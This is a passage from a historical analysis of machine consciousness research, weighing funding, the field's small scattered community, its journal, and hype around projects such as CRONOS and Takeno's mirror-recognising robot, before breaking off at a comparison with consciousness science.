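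## Scarce and short-lived funding

When Owen Holland moved on from CRONOS to ECCEROBOT, he got a larger grant for a project whose official description does not mention consciousness. This seems to support the view that funding held the field back, but that view may mean that there was little money, that it came in single grants too short to keep a group together, or that funders withheld it because of the subject. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a generous grant can still end too soon and a small one may be small for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

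### Who paid

| Project | Funder | Sum | Years | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | US Office of Naval Research | $1,500,000, in several grants | Five-year project | Assigning sailors to posts |
| Banbury workshop | Swartz Foundation | Unknown | May 2001 | "Can a machine be conscious?" |
| CRONOS | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), UK | £493,290 | Three years, to July 2007 | "Machine consciousness through internal modelling" |
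| ECCEROBOT | European Union | €2,334,875 towards a total cost of €2,999,276 | 2009–2011 | "Cognitive Systems, Interaction, Robotics" |
| Haikonen's architecture | Not established | Not established | Under construction in 2007 | Not established |
| Chella's Cicerobot | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| SRI workshops | Not established | Not established | Summer 2017 | "Technology and consciousness" |

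Nobody can add up the field's income without filling the gaps in the funding record. Haikonen worked for Nokia and Chella for the University of Palermo, so their employers presumably paid their salaries, but the sources considered here don't show who paid for their machines. In their acknowledgments, Rushby and Sanchez thank David Sahner and John Murray for organising the SRI workshops, but name no sponsor. The opening of Aleksander's *Reverse Engineering the Mind* mentions "many organisations" developing products that include machine consciousness programmes with commercial uses. That suggests some industrial funding, but doesn't show how much.

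IDA had the largest known budget of the early projects. The University of Memphis' *IDA and LIDA* puts the Navy's grants to Stan Franklin at $1.5 million, or $300,000 a year if they covered the five-year project evenly. The university presents IDA as a way to have a computer do tedious but exacting work. Franklin told other researchers that the program was "conscious" in his technical sense, but the Navy had a practical reason to pay for it even if no one there cared about global workspace theory.

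### A grant for a conscious robot

The CRONOS grant is the best documented. *Ground-breaking research to develop “conscious” robot* (2004), a press release reprinted in the journal *Industrial Robot*, reports that the money came from the EPSRC's Adventure Fund, which supported "highly adventurous and risky research". The fund accepted 13 of almost 700 applicants, about 2 per cent. *Scientists aim to develop conscious robot*, a news item from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, gives a figure of €700,000, which appears to be the same grant converted into euros.

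Holland was open about the subject when he sought funding. Conscious Robots (2007) gives the project's title as "Machine consciousness through internal modelling", and Holland said publicly that the team would try to build systems with a form of artificial consciousness. He also said that there was quite a high risk of failure, but that even if the team detected no consciousness, the work would teach them about human-like vision and help people build more intelligent robots. The EPSRC could therefore have thought the grant worthwhile without expecting a conscious robot.

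A public funder chose a proposal with machine consciousness in its title from almost 700 applications, which is strong evidence against any general refusal to fund the subject. But the Adventure Fund was a special scheme for high-risk research. It may have been the only part of the EPSRC where such a proposal had a chance, and a project funded there for its novelty might have found it harder to get further funding three years later. The sources do not show whether Holland applied for it.

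### What changed with the name

According to *ECCEROBOT*, a third party's copy of the EU's project data, the EU contributed €2.33 million of the project's €3 million total cost. Evans-Pughe calls the funding a "€3m EU grant", about six times the number of pounds that CRONOS received, which overstates the difference. The EU contribution was more than three times the CRONOS grant, but five partners shared it. An equal split would have given each partner about €467,000 over three years, about a third more than the €350,000 that Essex and Bristol would each have received from an equal split of the CRONOS grant.

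The new label was "Cognitive Systems, Interaction, Robotics", the name of the EU programme that funded the project. According to CORDIS, the partners aimed to build a robot with humanlike bones, joints, muscles and tendons, learn to control it, and use its humanlike body to produce "some human-like cognitive features". The ECCEROBOT homepage also lists the cognitive features last.

Much of CRONOS survived under this description. The partners already had the design for a suitable torso, and they planned to assess physics-based internal models as a way to control the robot, alongside classical control theory and sensory-motor strategies. The team also reused many parts of the old software architecture, but left out the search for signs of consciousness in the robot's "brain", which the EPSRC project had promised.

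So the work changed along with the name, and in one respect it improved. CRONOS had no other robot to be compared with, whereas the ECCEROBOT partners planned to assess internal models alongside other control methods and to compare their robot's results with those of RobotCub, another EU project. A reviewer with no opinion about consciousness could reasonably have preferred the ECCEROBOT proposal.

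Other things changed besides the name. Holland had moved to the University of Sussex, according to ETF Robotics' *ECCEROBOT*, a page by the Belgrade partner. He also had a different funder, more collaborators and a robot body that had already attracted interest. Anyone applying to a programme on cognitive systems and robotics would describe their work in those terms, whatever the reviewers thought of the word "consciousness". The sequence of grants is consistent with renaming having helped, but does not establish that it did. To isolate the effect of the name, we would need the same proposal submitted under both labels, or at least a referee's comment on the choice of words.

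There is more direct evidence of how the subject affected a funder from the Swartz Foundation, whose founder, Jerry Swartz, explained his reasoning. The foundation's charter mentions consciousness, yet he thought that any meeting about it threatened to be "a parlous, if not actually perilous, exercise". Consciousness had come up as a side topic at a 1999 meeting on the cortex and the thalamus, two connected parts of the brain. This led the foundation to think that a workshop on consciousness could succeed if it focused on a component that neurobiologists already studied. It therefore sponsored a meeting in 2000 on attention and consciousness in animals, and only then the one on conscious machines.

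Swartz was a sympathetic funder, but even he approached consciousness through attention. His caution delayed the meeting but did not prevent it. The foundation paid for around twenty people to discuss the question for three days, under a very open title. It does not seem to have returned to the subject regularly. The Banbury meetings its website lists by title for 2006 to 2008 were about the cortex, nonconscious processing, and attention.

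### How little money was there?

In August 2003 the Guardian called the CRONOS award the "biggest ever grant" to build a conscious robot, as quoted in Joho the Blog's *Grant for Consciousness* (2003). If that was right, nobody had yet received more than about half a million pounds for this purpose. But the claim depends on how grants are labelled. Franklin's grants for IDA were worth more, but IDA was a program rather than a robot, and the Navy was paying for job assignments. Emanuel Diamant's complaint about "abundant funding" covered a still wider range of work on cognition and robotics. The field therefore looks poorer if one counts only grants with "consciousness" in the title than if one counts everything its researchers worked on.

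The CRONOS grant came to about £164,000 a year. With this money, two universities had to develop a human-sized robot, a detailed simulation of it and a vision system modelled on the brain. More engineers may well have finished sooner, but a shortage of money does not explain all the weaknesses in the field's experiments. Ziemke's group, for example, could have repeated its blindfolded robot experiment without the predictions at almost no cost.

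Money was therefore a bigger obstacle for people who wanted to build complete robots than for those who worked with small simulations. The few sums on record suggest that most projects had modest budgets, but the Finnish and Italian figures and those for Aleksander's work at Imperial College are missing, so the available sums can't support a claim about the whole field.

### A grant that ended before the experiment

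The evidence that funding was short-lived is better. The EPSRC's CRONOS grant paid for the equipment but ended about a year before the team could begin the intended experiment. ECCEROBOT did not start until January 2009, and its funding was mainly for work on movement. Holland wanted more support to continue the work on imagination.

A longer grant could have made a difference. RobotCub, which involved eleven European research centres and had the stated aim of supporting research on embodied cognition, ran for 65 months from September 2004 (RobotCub, 2010). A CRONOS grant of the same length would have lasted until about the end of 2009. That would have left more than a year for experiments, although Holland still expected a great deal of engineering work on the robot's model of itself.

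The team shares some responsibility for the mismatch. It knew from the start that it had three years, but chose a complicated humanlike body instead of the simpler robot Holland had once proposed. A smaller project could have reached its main experiment before the grant ended. But the humanlike body was part of the theory the team wanted to test, so a simpler robot would have tested a different version of it.

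The Navy supported Franklin's group through several awards, and the group finished the program, so IDA does not fit the pattern of a single short grant. But IDA depended on one customer, and when that customer changed its plans, there was no longer a prospect of putting IDA into service. The claim that short grants broke up groups is therefore well supported for CRONOS but unproven for the rest of the field.

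### Prejudice or good judgement?

The sources considered here include no rejected proposal for machine consciousness research, no referee's report and no statement by a funder that it would not support the subject. Such documents are usually confidential, so their absence from the public record would be weak evidence that funders turned nobody away. But without them, the evidence that funders withheld money because of the subject is indirect.

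In a survey by Matthias Michel and colleagues, consciousness researchers reported particular trouble getting grants. Browning and Veit add that about 78 per cent of those surveyed, experts and non-experts together, thought the study of consciousness was making progress. Researchers therefore had trouble getting funding despite a fairly favourable view of the field among respondents, though those respondents did not necessarily sit on grant panels. Some consciousness research did get funded. The European Research Council later gave Anil Seth €2.43 million over five years for a project called CONSCIOUS.

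Funders may also have judged the work correctly, in which case money was scarce because the demonstrations were weak, rather than the reverse. By the time ECCEROBOT began, CRONOS had produced a successful robot body, but its results on consciousness were predictions that David Gamez had made for one neural network and that nobody could confirm. It therefore made sense to pay for more work on the body. The same reasoning could explain why other funders were not eager to support another conscious robot.

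The European reviewers of ECCEROBOT probably could not have known how the experiment on consciousness would turn out. ECCEROBOT answered a call with a 2007 reference number, and the team reached the experimental stage only in the summer of 2008. Since reviewing a proposal and agreeing a contract take months, the partners had probably applied before then. The reviewers would have seen only that the robot existed and the experiment had not happened. This would have been a sound reason to prefer the work on movement, but they would have been judging an unfinished project rather than a failed one, and it was unfinished partly because its grant had ended.

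### Cheap theories and expensive tests

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who helped develop integrated information theory, complained more broadly in 2026 that nobody had "tried throwing money at the consciousness problem" (*We Consciousness Researchers Have Failed You*, The Intrinsic Perspective). Of the 103,280 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 2007 and 2017, he counts five that directly studied the contents of consciousness, and he guesses that they were worth at most a couple of million dollars altogether. He excludes another twelve on states of consciousness because they seem to include more clinical research, such as work on anaesthesia.

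Hoel thinks this shortage led researchers to make their names with theories of their own, because experiments require money and proposing a theory doesn't. After thirty years of this, he argues, there were so many theories that nobody could pick out a promising one. He wants funders to bring people together to test theories in bulk and eliminate the bad ones.

He blames researchers as well as funders. He writes that paid positions are hard to get, but that those who had them often treated consciousness as a pleasant academic exercise and promoted their favourite theories at conferences. This criticism of his own field is more disinterested than his case for more money, because he has founded a research institute, Bicameral Labs, and appeals for financiers in the same essay.

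His NIH figures are little evidence about funding for conscious machines, since a medical research agency is unlikely to fund robots. A count of grants on the contents of consciousness could also miss relevant studies labeled as attention or perception. The Swartz Foundation had found consciousness easier to handle under labels like these.

The argument about incentives also fits the part of machine consciousness research that produced axioms, scales and definitions, which required little beyond the researchers' time. It fits the robot builders less well, since they did build things, but they depended on theories from consciousness science, and Holland complained that these were too vague to build from. If Hoel is right, a lack of money for testing theories of human consciousness may have harmed machine consciousness research indirectly, by leaving engineers with many designs to choose from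 and little reason to prefer one.

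## A small community spread over many countries and journals

Even with longer grants, the field's engineers would have needed other groups to repeat their experiments and younger researchers to continue them. According to the small-community explanation, they had neither, because there were too few of them and they worked too far apart to form a discipline. Size and distance are separate problems, since twelve people in one building can easily compare results but will still struggle to fill a journal.

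### Where they worked and met

The twelve researchers who appear most often in the field's programmes worked at eleven institutions in six countries. Only Imperial College London had two of them, Igor Aleksander and Murray Shanahan. But four of the eleven institutions were in England, and Imperial, Essex and Sussex were close enough to one another for day trips.

The meetings were more spread out. These are the ten that Gamez lists:

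| Year | Place | Group working there, or larger event |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Cold Spring Harbor, US | Swartz Foundation workshop |
| 2001 | Skövde, Sweden | Tom Ziemke's group |
| 2002 | Memphis, US | Stan Franklin's group |
| 2003 | Birmingham, UK | Aaron Sloman's university |
| 2003 | Turin, Italy | Not established |
| 2004 | Antwerp, Belgium | Not established |
| 2005 | Hertfordshire, UK | AISB symposium |
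| 2006 | Lesvos, Greece | Apparently the Brain-Inspired Cognitive Systems conference |
| 2007 | Washington, US | Probably the AAAI symposium |
| 2008 | São Luís, Brazil | Not established |

The meetings on Gamez's list took place in seven countries, and no town appears twice. A doctoral student in Memphis who could not afford to fly to Europe would have waited five years for the next one they could attend. The list omits a 2006 symposium on machine consciousness in Bristol, though Gamez's references include papers from it. With that symposium and Nokia's Helsinki workshop included, there were six meetings in the first four years and six in the last four.

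The best-known researchers travelled, and could meet about once a year. Pentti Haikonen and Antonio Chella both contributed to the 2005 symposium, according to AISB, and Gamez cites papers by both from Lesvos. Both appear again in researchr's (2007) listing for the AAAI symposium, along with the Memphis group and Germund Hesslow from Lund. In 2005, Chrisley and colleagues counted the spread in the field's favour, citing a "spate of recent international workshops" as evidence that it was emerging swiftly.

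But the meetings never became a single annual series. In September 2013, twelve years after the Banbury workshop, researchers met in Taormina, Sicily, for a workshop held alongside a European conference on artificial life. Conscious Robots announced it as the *First International Workshop on Artificial Consciousness* (2013), though the organisers may have meant only that it was the first under that name.

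By then, machine consciousness had no annual meeting of its own, but a broader field did. Researchers on biologically inspired cognitive architectures (BICA), who design artificial minds on principles taken from the brain, had held meetings since 2008 and had formed a society. *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2012* (Chella 2012) includes papers from that year's meeting by Aleksander and Helen Morton, by Haikonen, and by Raúl Arrabales and his Madrid colleagues. Machine consciousness researchers therefore had somewhere to meet, but under another name and among researchers with other interests.

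### Who wrote for the journal

Chella also edited the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. Its announcement on Conscious Robots described a place where scholars could "present, compare and evaluate their work". The authors of the first issue, named in Conscious Robots' *First Issue of the IJMC* (2009), can be compared with those of 2014, listed by PhilArchive, and of 2020, listed in dblp's *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness, Volume 7* (2020):

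| Issue or volume | Authors | Of these, authors in the first issue |
|---|---|---|
| First issue, June 2009 | 18 | 18 |
| June 2014 | 13 | 6 |
| December 2014 | 7 | 0 |
| Whole of 2020, after the relaunch | 29 | 6 |

The lists contain 53 different people. Only four (Aleksander, Piotr Boltuc, Ron Chrisley and Ricardo Sanz) appear in all three years, 2009, 2014 and 2020, and another six appear in two. The lists leave out most of the issues before 2014, so they can't show what share of the whole run the regulars wrote. They also understate how many people stayed in the field, since Haikonen was active in 2009 but did not write for the first issue.

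No small group wrote most of the items, and nobody had more than one of the seventeen in the 2014 volume. Aleksander, one of the most persistent contributors, had something in every volume from 2009 to 2014, according to these lists and his publications page at Imperial College London, but it was often a short comment.

The two issues of 2014 shared no authors. In June, established members of the field reviewed each other's books, while in December seven people from outside that group wrote five full articles. So the journal could still attract new authors in its last year.

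The journal relied heavily on special issues. The third issue consisted of Sloman's paper and commentaries on it, and the fourth, according to Conscious Robots, contained selected papers from a BICA meeting. Another special issue came from a 2011 workshop in Britain. The seventeen papers on mind uploading published in June 2012 ran to 312 pages, compared with 176 for the whole of 2014. Special issues made up so much of the journal that ordinary submissions were probably scarce.

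One reason may be that leading researchers continued to publish outside the field's own journal. Haikonen's paper on XCR-1, an experimental robot with his neural architecture, appeared in *Cognitive Computation* (Springer Professional, *Ausgabe 2/2011*, 2011). Franklin had written for the first issue of the field's journal, but his group's paper on LIDA, the successor to IDA, appeared in an engineering journal (dblp, *IEEE Transactions on Autonomous Mental Development, Volume 6*, 2014).

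This made sense for anyone who wanted roboticists to use their design, because few roboticists would have looked for it in a journal on machine consciousness. The founders wanted to unite the field and make it more visible, but a paper published there to help unite the field might have drawn more attention elsewhere.

### Why the journal stopped

Nobody has shown that the journal closed for lack of papers. Its last issue was thin but had about a hundred pages of articles. A journal can also close because too few libraries subscribe or because its editor no longer has time for it.

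An explanation from the editor, Chella, would help, but the sources considered here do not include one. He wrote an editorial for the relaunch in March 2020, and World Scientific's page for the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* links to an interview he gave about it to the Italian National Research Council's magazine.

The relaunched journal kept Chella as editor and continued the old volume numbering, starting at 7 after volume 6 in 2014. The new title put artificial intelligence first, which may have been an attempt to reach more readers, though the title alone is weak evidence of that.

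The gap could still have done harm. Rushby and Sanchez suggested that, without a central forum, researchers were repeating earlier work. But Stanislas Dehaene and Olivia Carter, the lead authors in their example, were writing as consciousness scientists, and neither appears in the author lists above. The 2009 paper that Rushby and Sanchez cite as a precedent is by Boltuc, who also wrote for the journal's first issue. A journal that continued after 2014 would have prevented the repetition only if people outside the field had read it.

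Damien Williams and John Murray's overview of SRI's 2017 workshops is a clearer case of delay. It appeared in the journal in March 2020, nearly three years after the meetings, although Rushby and Sanchez's report had been available since 2018.

### What a small field finds difficult

Replication is unlikely in a field with few research groups, even when everyone approves of it. If one group in twenty repeated another group's experiment each year, a field of a thousand groups would produce fifty replications a year, while a field of twelve would produce about one every twenty months.

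Gamez's review reports no case in which a second group repeated a machine consciousness experiment to check the result. The closest case is Shanahan's second workspace model, which was based on simulations by Dehaene's group. Shanahan built it from simulated neurons that communicate in brief pulses, and showed that it could move through a series of stable states. This extended the earlier work but did not check its results.

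Training is another difficulty. A doctoral programme can teach each new group of students the same methods and have them repeat standard experiments. The sources considered here record individual theses, including those of Gamez and Haikonen, but no doctoral programme in machine consciousness. The University of Helsinki's *Seminar* (2012) describes a seminar on consciousness in brains and machines that Aapo Hyvärinen led in spring 2012. Consciousness was that year's topic for a regular neuroinformatics seminar, so students could not count on studying it there the following year. It is unknown whether the lack of a doctoral programme drove anyone away.

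Some projects also depended on one person. Nobody built Leonard Angel's design for a conscious machine. Rodney Cotterill was developing CyberChild himself, and these sources don't mention anyone else continuing it. But a one-person project could still produce a machine. Haikonen's architecture was incomplete when Gamez reviewed it, but by 2011 Haikonen had a robot, which he described in a paper as its only author.

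Finally, a small field has few independent reviewers. Two collections on machine consciousness appeared in 2007, and the editors of one asked their contributors to review the other. Eight did, together with Uziel Awret, in the article by Aleksander and colleagues. These reviewers understood the work, but several had rival theories or machines of their own, so outsiders had reason to discount both their praise and their criticism. Not every reviewer came from this group, however. Drew McDermott, who had called consciousness only marginally relevant to AI, reviewed Aleksander and Morton's book for the June 2014 issue.

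### Would it have helped to be closer together?

Saying that the field stayed marginal because it had few people is partly circular, since "marginal" largely means having few posts and papers. The field's small size is an explanation only if it kept the field from growing, for example because students saw no jobs and chose other subjects. That is plausible, but these sources do not document a case.

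Researchers in the field were scattered from the start. Aleksander was building neural networks in London and Franklin was building software agents in Memphis before the meetings of the 2000s brought researchers like them together. A later loss of reputation therefore cannot have scattered them. But the field's low standing may well have kept them apart, because a university that thought the subject important could have hired several of them to form a centre.

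Ziemke in Skövde and Hesslow in Lund worked together on the blindfolded robot despite the distance. Although Aleksander and Shanahan were both at Imperial, they disagreed about the global workspace.

The CRONOS team also offered SpikeStream, its program for simulating neural networks, as a free download. Another group could have used it to repeat the team's simulations, though it would have needed a reason to. Gamez names no outside users, but the program was new when he wrote.

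A shared task could have provided that reason. Dehaene's group simulated the attentional blink in 2003, and Wenjie Huang, Chella and Angelo Cangelosi published their own workspace simulation of it in 2022, listed in dblp's *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness, Volume 9*. They also simulated "lag-1 sparing", the finding that people often do notice the second target if it comes immediately after the first. Psychologists had already measured both effects in people, so two groups far apart in place and time could try to reproduce the same results.

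The groups with Khepera robots had no such target. A common obstacle test with published scores would probably have helped them more than moving to the same city. It could also have brought in people from outside the field, since a robotics student could have tried to beat the scores with an ordinary controller without taking any view on consciousness.

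## Publicity, hype and the field's reputation

The last of the six explanations is that inflated claims and excited press coverage made other scientists lose respect for machine consciousness research. The word "hype" covers three different problems here. Researchers may have claimed more than their machines could do, journalists may have exaggerated modest claims, or the word "consciousness" may have put scientists off whatever anyone claimed. More careful writing would have solved the first problem and perhaps eased the second, but done little about the third.

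### A "conscious" robot, with and without quotation marks

The University of Essex put "conscious" in quotation marks when it announced CRONOS in *Ground-breaking research to develop “conscious” robot*. The Guardian's report of a record grant on 26 August 2003 did the same, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Will fact match fiction as scientists start work on thinking robot?* (2003). CORDIS omitted the quotation marks and described a project "to develop a conscious robot", but reported that Owen Holland was cautious about his chances.

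The writer David Weinberger responded the same day on Joho the Blog. He objected to the project's premise that consciousness consists of an internal representation of the world, which he called the most persistent error in AI. He didn't accuse anyone of exaggerating, and since the premise was Holland's own, he would have raised the same objection to a more sober article.

In February 2009, Evans-Pughe wrote in the engineering magazine *E&T* that "disappointingly, no conspicuously conscious form of machine life" had emerged from the team's laboratories, but she also called it unfair to say that the project had failed. Both judgments could be true, because the robot that the university had promised existed, but the experiments on imagination had barely begun, the search for signs of consciousness had produced only Gamez's unconfirmed predictions, and she reported no finding about humanlike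 vision.

The announcement had promised only an attempt, and Holland had warned that it might fail, so the team had not misled anyone about the likely result. But one description of the project, Conscious Robots' *CRONOS Project*, went further by listing "systematic methods for identifying and describing the conscious states of the system" among the project's components. A method for describing a system's conscious states assumes that it has some, whereas a search for signs of consciousness might find none.

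### Takeno's robot and the mirror

Junichi Takeno, a roboticist at Meiji University in Japan, claimed much more. He put a neural network into a physical Khepera robot and had it imitate whatever moved in front of it. The program calculated how often the two robots' behaviour matched:

| What the robot faced | Rate of matching behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own reflection | About 70% |
| A second robot that it controlled by cable | About 60% |
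| A second robot running the same program | About 50% |

If the rate reached 60 per cent, the robot classed whatever it was facing as itself.

This could be a sensible way for a robot to work out which movements it is causing, but it is much simpler than the test psychologists give to animals. Conscious Robots' *Can a robot pass the mirror test?* explains that they typically paint an odourless mark on an anaesthetised animal's forehead, then see whether the animal uses the mirror to investigate the mark on its own body. Takeno's robot had no mark to find. Its rule also put the robot on the cable right at the threshold for "self", which Takeno accepted, comparing that robot to a person's hands and feet. He admitted that his robot could not tell itself from every possible robot, because it would take a sufficiently capable one for part of itself.

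He nevertheless presented the result as a world first. *The Self-Aware Robot* (Takeno, 2006) went on to forecast cars that would drive an unconscious driver to safety, interpreting machines that would tell jokes, and robots that would comfort the sick. Two years later, *A Robot Succeeds in 100% Mirror Image Cognition* (Takeno, 2008) declared "100% success" by "a conscious robot". By 100% he meant that the robot treated its reflection as even closer to itself than it did the robot on the cable, since the reflection always matched better. The figure was not a rate of matching behaviour.

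Takeno also wrote that other engineers' robots might pass a mirror test without this explaining anything about consciousness. He thought his own robot was different because he had built it from a definition of consciousness, "consistency of cognition and behavior". A reader who rejected that definition therefore had no reason to call the robot conscious, however well it did on the test.

Some of the press coverage was more cautious than Takeno was. The headline of Staedter's (2005) Discovery News article, *Robot Demonstrates Self Awareness*, made the strong claim, but the text called the robot only a big step towards self-aware machines. Boing Boing (2005) weakened this the next day to "arguably a step". TechRadar's *Self-aware robot may help restore lost limbs* was less cautious. It reported that an "artificially conscious robot" could recognise itself "almost 100 per cent of the time",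 presenting Takeno's unusual percentage as an ordinary success rate.

Within the field, Raúl Arrabales wrote on Conscious Robots that he was "reluctant to claim that they are self-conscious". Outside it, strong language did not always hurt a paper's reception. Takeno lists a best-paper award from a 2005 conference on applied AI for a paper whose title begins "Conscious Robot". *Research and Development of Conscious Robot* (Komatsu and Takeno, 2010) described the aim as giving a robot "a function similar to human consciousness". Takeno had used almost the same words in 2006, and the 2010 paper still had "Conscious Robot" in its title, so the milder wording does not show a retreat under criticism.

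Journalists also exaggerated the abilities of other robots. In 2012, when a Yale robot called Nico made news for its work with mirrors, Gizmodo complained that much of the media had misinterpreted the research and understated what real self-awareness requires.

### Holland's forecast

In March 2017 the blog Conscious Entities posted a video in which Holland predicted that people under thirty would meet a conscious robot. The blogger called it "a blast of old-fashioned optimism" and said AI's history was full of similar projects that had come to nothing.

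Holland replied that the talk was five years old and for a general audience, and that the blogger had almost parodied his position. He also predicted, more boldly, that within three years all the major AI businesses would have machine consciousness teams working with real or virtual robots. He was setting up Conscious Machines Ltd, so he had a commercial reason to sound confident.

Neither forecast can explain much about the field before 2020. Someone aged 29 at the time of the talk would turn 80 in the 2060s, so the first prediction cannot have failed yet. The second reached its deadline in 2020, when *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* reported that machine learning researchers still largely ignored the subject. The blogger's reaction shows that a forecast can immediately make a speaker look foolish to at least one well-informed reader, but by 2012 the field had already been marginal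 for two decades.

### How much did the researchers overclaim?

Takeno was unusual. Only two of the sixteen systems counted earlier from Gamez's review came with anything close to a claim of real experience. Vincenzo Tagliasco, writing in the collection that Aleksander and colleagues reviewed, described an artificial conscious being as one that "appears to be conscious" because it behaves like a conscious human. The reviewers summarise him as saying that copying human consciousness was not under consideration.

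Aleksander's own record is mixed. In *Igor Aleksander*, an interview for *Philosophy Now*, he told Moore that when an earlier interviewer suggested one of his systems was conscious, he replied, "No, that's absolute rubbish". By the time of *Can machines ever be conscious?* (Aleksander and Lanier, 1996), he was arguing that his neural system Magnus was "not mere simulation" and that in theory such a machine could develop a will of its own. He added that nobody could build a machine that everyone would agree was conscious. He was asking what machinery an organism would need to decide that it was itself conscious, a more modest question than the one in the article's title.

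Aleksander was less careful when describing other people's work. In his Robohub article, he wrote that IDA "completely replaced" the human agents who assign sailors to posts, but it never entered service. He also reported that Baars and Franklin considered IDA conscious because it simulated processes essential to human consciousness. Aleksander said he was sceptical of the claim, which goes beyond the technical sense in which Franklin had called the program "conscious". Someone who knew the field only from this article would have thought its best-known program more useful and more controversial than it was.

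More often, researchers gave ordinary mechanisms impressive names. Antonio Chella claimed that new robots "must show some form of artificial consciousness" to cope with unfamiliar surroundings. One of the nine reviewers in *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* replied that Lego robots in first-year university courses already met Chella's description. Chella's museum-guide robot had a "conscious perception loop", but the reviewer saw nothing in the diagram to justify the word "conscious". The reviewer called the engineering competent but predicted that "most roboticists will simply ignore these terms anyway".

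If the prediction was right, the inflated names may have done less harm than expected, because roboticists would have ignored them and examined the machine. However, they would have found that it used methods they already knew.

### What people say the word cost them

The clearest testimony comes from Hod Lipson, a roboticist who was an assistant professor at Cornell in the early 2000s. In a New York Times profile reprinted by Khaleej Times, he recalled being told then, "Don't talk about the c-word; you won't get tenure". He therefore disguised his interest in consciousness as work on robots that could detect damage to their own bodies and adapt. After he had tenure and a reputation, he began to say openly that his goal, which he called "bigger than curing cancer", was to build conscious robots.

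Lipson's account is good evidence of his own behaviour, and he had given a similar one in Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?* (2019). It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if he had ignored the advice, because he does not name anyone who lost a job over the word, and he told the story many years later, when his career had turned out well. He told Quanta that people in robotics and AI avoided consciousness because it was "too fluffy", nobody knew what it meant, and they saw themselves as serious people, which is a different explanation from hype.

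In 2006 Lipson had a starfish-shaped robot that built a model of its own body and used it to learn to move, which is close to what Holland was attempting with CRONOS. It is not among the sixteen systems from Gamez's review. Unlike those projects, Lipson had an ordinary method to compare with his own. He told Quanta that his benchmark was the body model an engineer would normally write by hand, and that he wanted the robot to learn one at least as good. If other researchers also hid an interest in machine consciousness, the field was larger than its publications suggest, and some of its best demonstrations counted as plain robotics.

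Takeno reported "strong mental resistance" to describing consciousness in physical and mathematical terms. He blamed a belief that humans are fundamentally different from machines, and added that researchers might also doubt they would find anything important early on. He gave no example of this resistance affecting a paper or a grant.

Robin Zebrowski, a cognitive scientist at Beloit College, looked back at the period in *Embracing the Mad Science of Machine Consciousness*, a 2024 post on the Blog of the APA. As an early-career researcher, she distanced herself from telepathy experiments presented at the main consciousness conference. Her account shows that consciousness research was associated with embarrassing work, which may have affected the reputation of anyone who used the word "consciousness". It does not show that she avoided machine consciousness, and she now wants researchers to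 use that name again.

She also kept her notes from a 1996 seminar in cognitive science. In them she quotes the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who taught the course, as saying that "conscious" was very likely a category the science of mind would have to give up. The notes are better evidence than a memory because she wrote them at the time. But Pylyshyn was predicting what would happen to a scientific concept, not warning students about their careers.

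Two grants give a rough idea of how much funding a project lost by using the word "consciousness". In 2005 the funder behind CRONOS gave £1.9 million to a project at Aberystwyth and six other universities to build a robot that would use the brain's "thought processes" and "think" for itself (*New robot to adopt human thought processes* (2005)). The project's description was about as bold as that of CRONOS but didn't mention consciousness. The total was almost four times as large, but an equal split would have given each university about £271,000, compared with £247,000 each for Essex and Bristol under CRONOS. Two successful projects cannot show how many others failed to get funding because they used the word, but in this case the team that used it received about as much per university.

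### Before or after the headlines?

The evidence suggests that the field's standing was no better before CRONOS and Takeno's robot made the news than after, which counts against the view that publicity damaged it. Zebrowski's seminar notes date from 1996, and the Swartz Foundation was nervous about holding any meeting on consciousness around 1999. Aleksander wrote in 2014 that fifteen years earlier people would have seen a computational approach to consciousness as "philosophical ignorance or perhaps sheer charlatanism". In *Almost Human*, an article in The Independent about the 2001 film *A.I.*, the Edinburgh AI professor Alan Bundy said robots like the ones in the film were "centuries away" because the conceptual problems were so great.

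Support did not collapse afterwards. Holland received a larger grant, although it was for work on movement. The field gained a journal in 2009, and its output at least doubled in the following decade. Aleksander thought that by 2014 the computational approach was "becoming commonplace in many research laboratories". That is hard to reconcile with about 34 papers a year, but he did see the approach's reputation as rising.

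Publicity may still have slowed the field's growth. A scientist who already thought the subject was fluffy would have taken a headline about a self-aware robot as confirmation, and might have declined to review a paper or take on a student. But no referee's report or rejected application in the sources considered here mentions press coverage, and neither Lipson nor Zebrowski blames it. They describe discomfort with the subject itself, and Lipson was hearing warnings about the word "consciousness" years before Takeno's robot appeared on Discovery News.

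## Comparison with other fields, and with the same field after 2020

Like the robot builders, psychologists and neuroscientists who study human consciousness had to use the awkward word "consciousness", couldn't agree on its definition, and faced the hard problem directly. Yet from the 1990s onwards they built a learned society, journals and laboratories. If the lack of a definition or the hard problem was enough to keep machine consciousness marginal, it should have held back the study of human consciousness too. Artificial life allows a similar comparison, because its researchers try to build lifelike systems without agreeing on what life is. So does machine consciousness after 2020, when interest rose although some of the old obstacles remained.

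### How consciousness science organised itself

The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness dates from 1994. Bernard Baars and David Chalmers sat on its first executive board, and it held its first conference in Claremont, California, in 1997. By June 2023 it had reached its 26th annual meeting, whereas machine consciousness researchers never established an annual series. Baars and Chalmers had both taken part in the Banbury workshop, so these researchers had colleagues who knew how to start a society.

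In 2015 the association adopted a new journal, *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, published by Oxford University Press. Anil Seth, Biyu He and Jakob Hohwy admitted in its launch article, *Editorial* (2015), that the field had no agreed definition of consciousness. They called this "not unusual in science", because definitions, theories and experiments often develop together. They also set the hard problem aside. They thought researchers could study the properties of consciousness without explaining why it exists, just as physicists have explained a great deal about the universe without explaining why there is one.

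Manzotti and Chella made a similar defence of robot consciousness, so the argument alone cannot explain the difference between the fields. But the argument works better for human consciousness. Erik Hoel writes in The Intrinsic Perspective that researchers all use "consciousness" to mean the stream of experience that starts when a person wakes from dreamless sleep, and that asking for more precision now is like asking for a perfect definition of electricity before Maxwell. Anyone who has woken up knows what he is referring to, but nobody could define a robot's consciousness this way, because nobody knew of a conscious robot.

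The theories did not converge as the field grew. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. It also reports that researchers do not agree even on which questions to ask. Researchers can evidently publish hundreds of experiments while disagreeing about the basics.

### What it could measure

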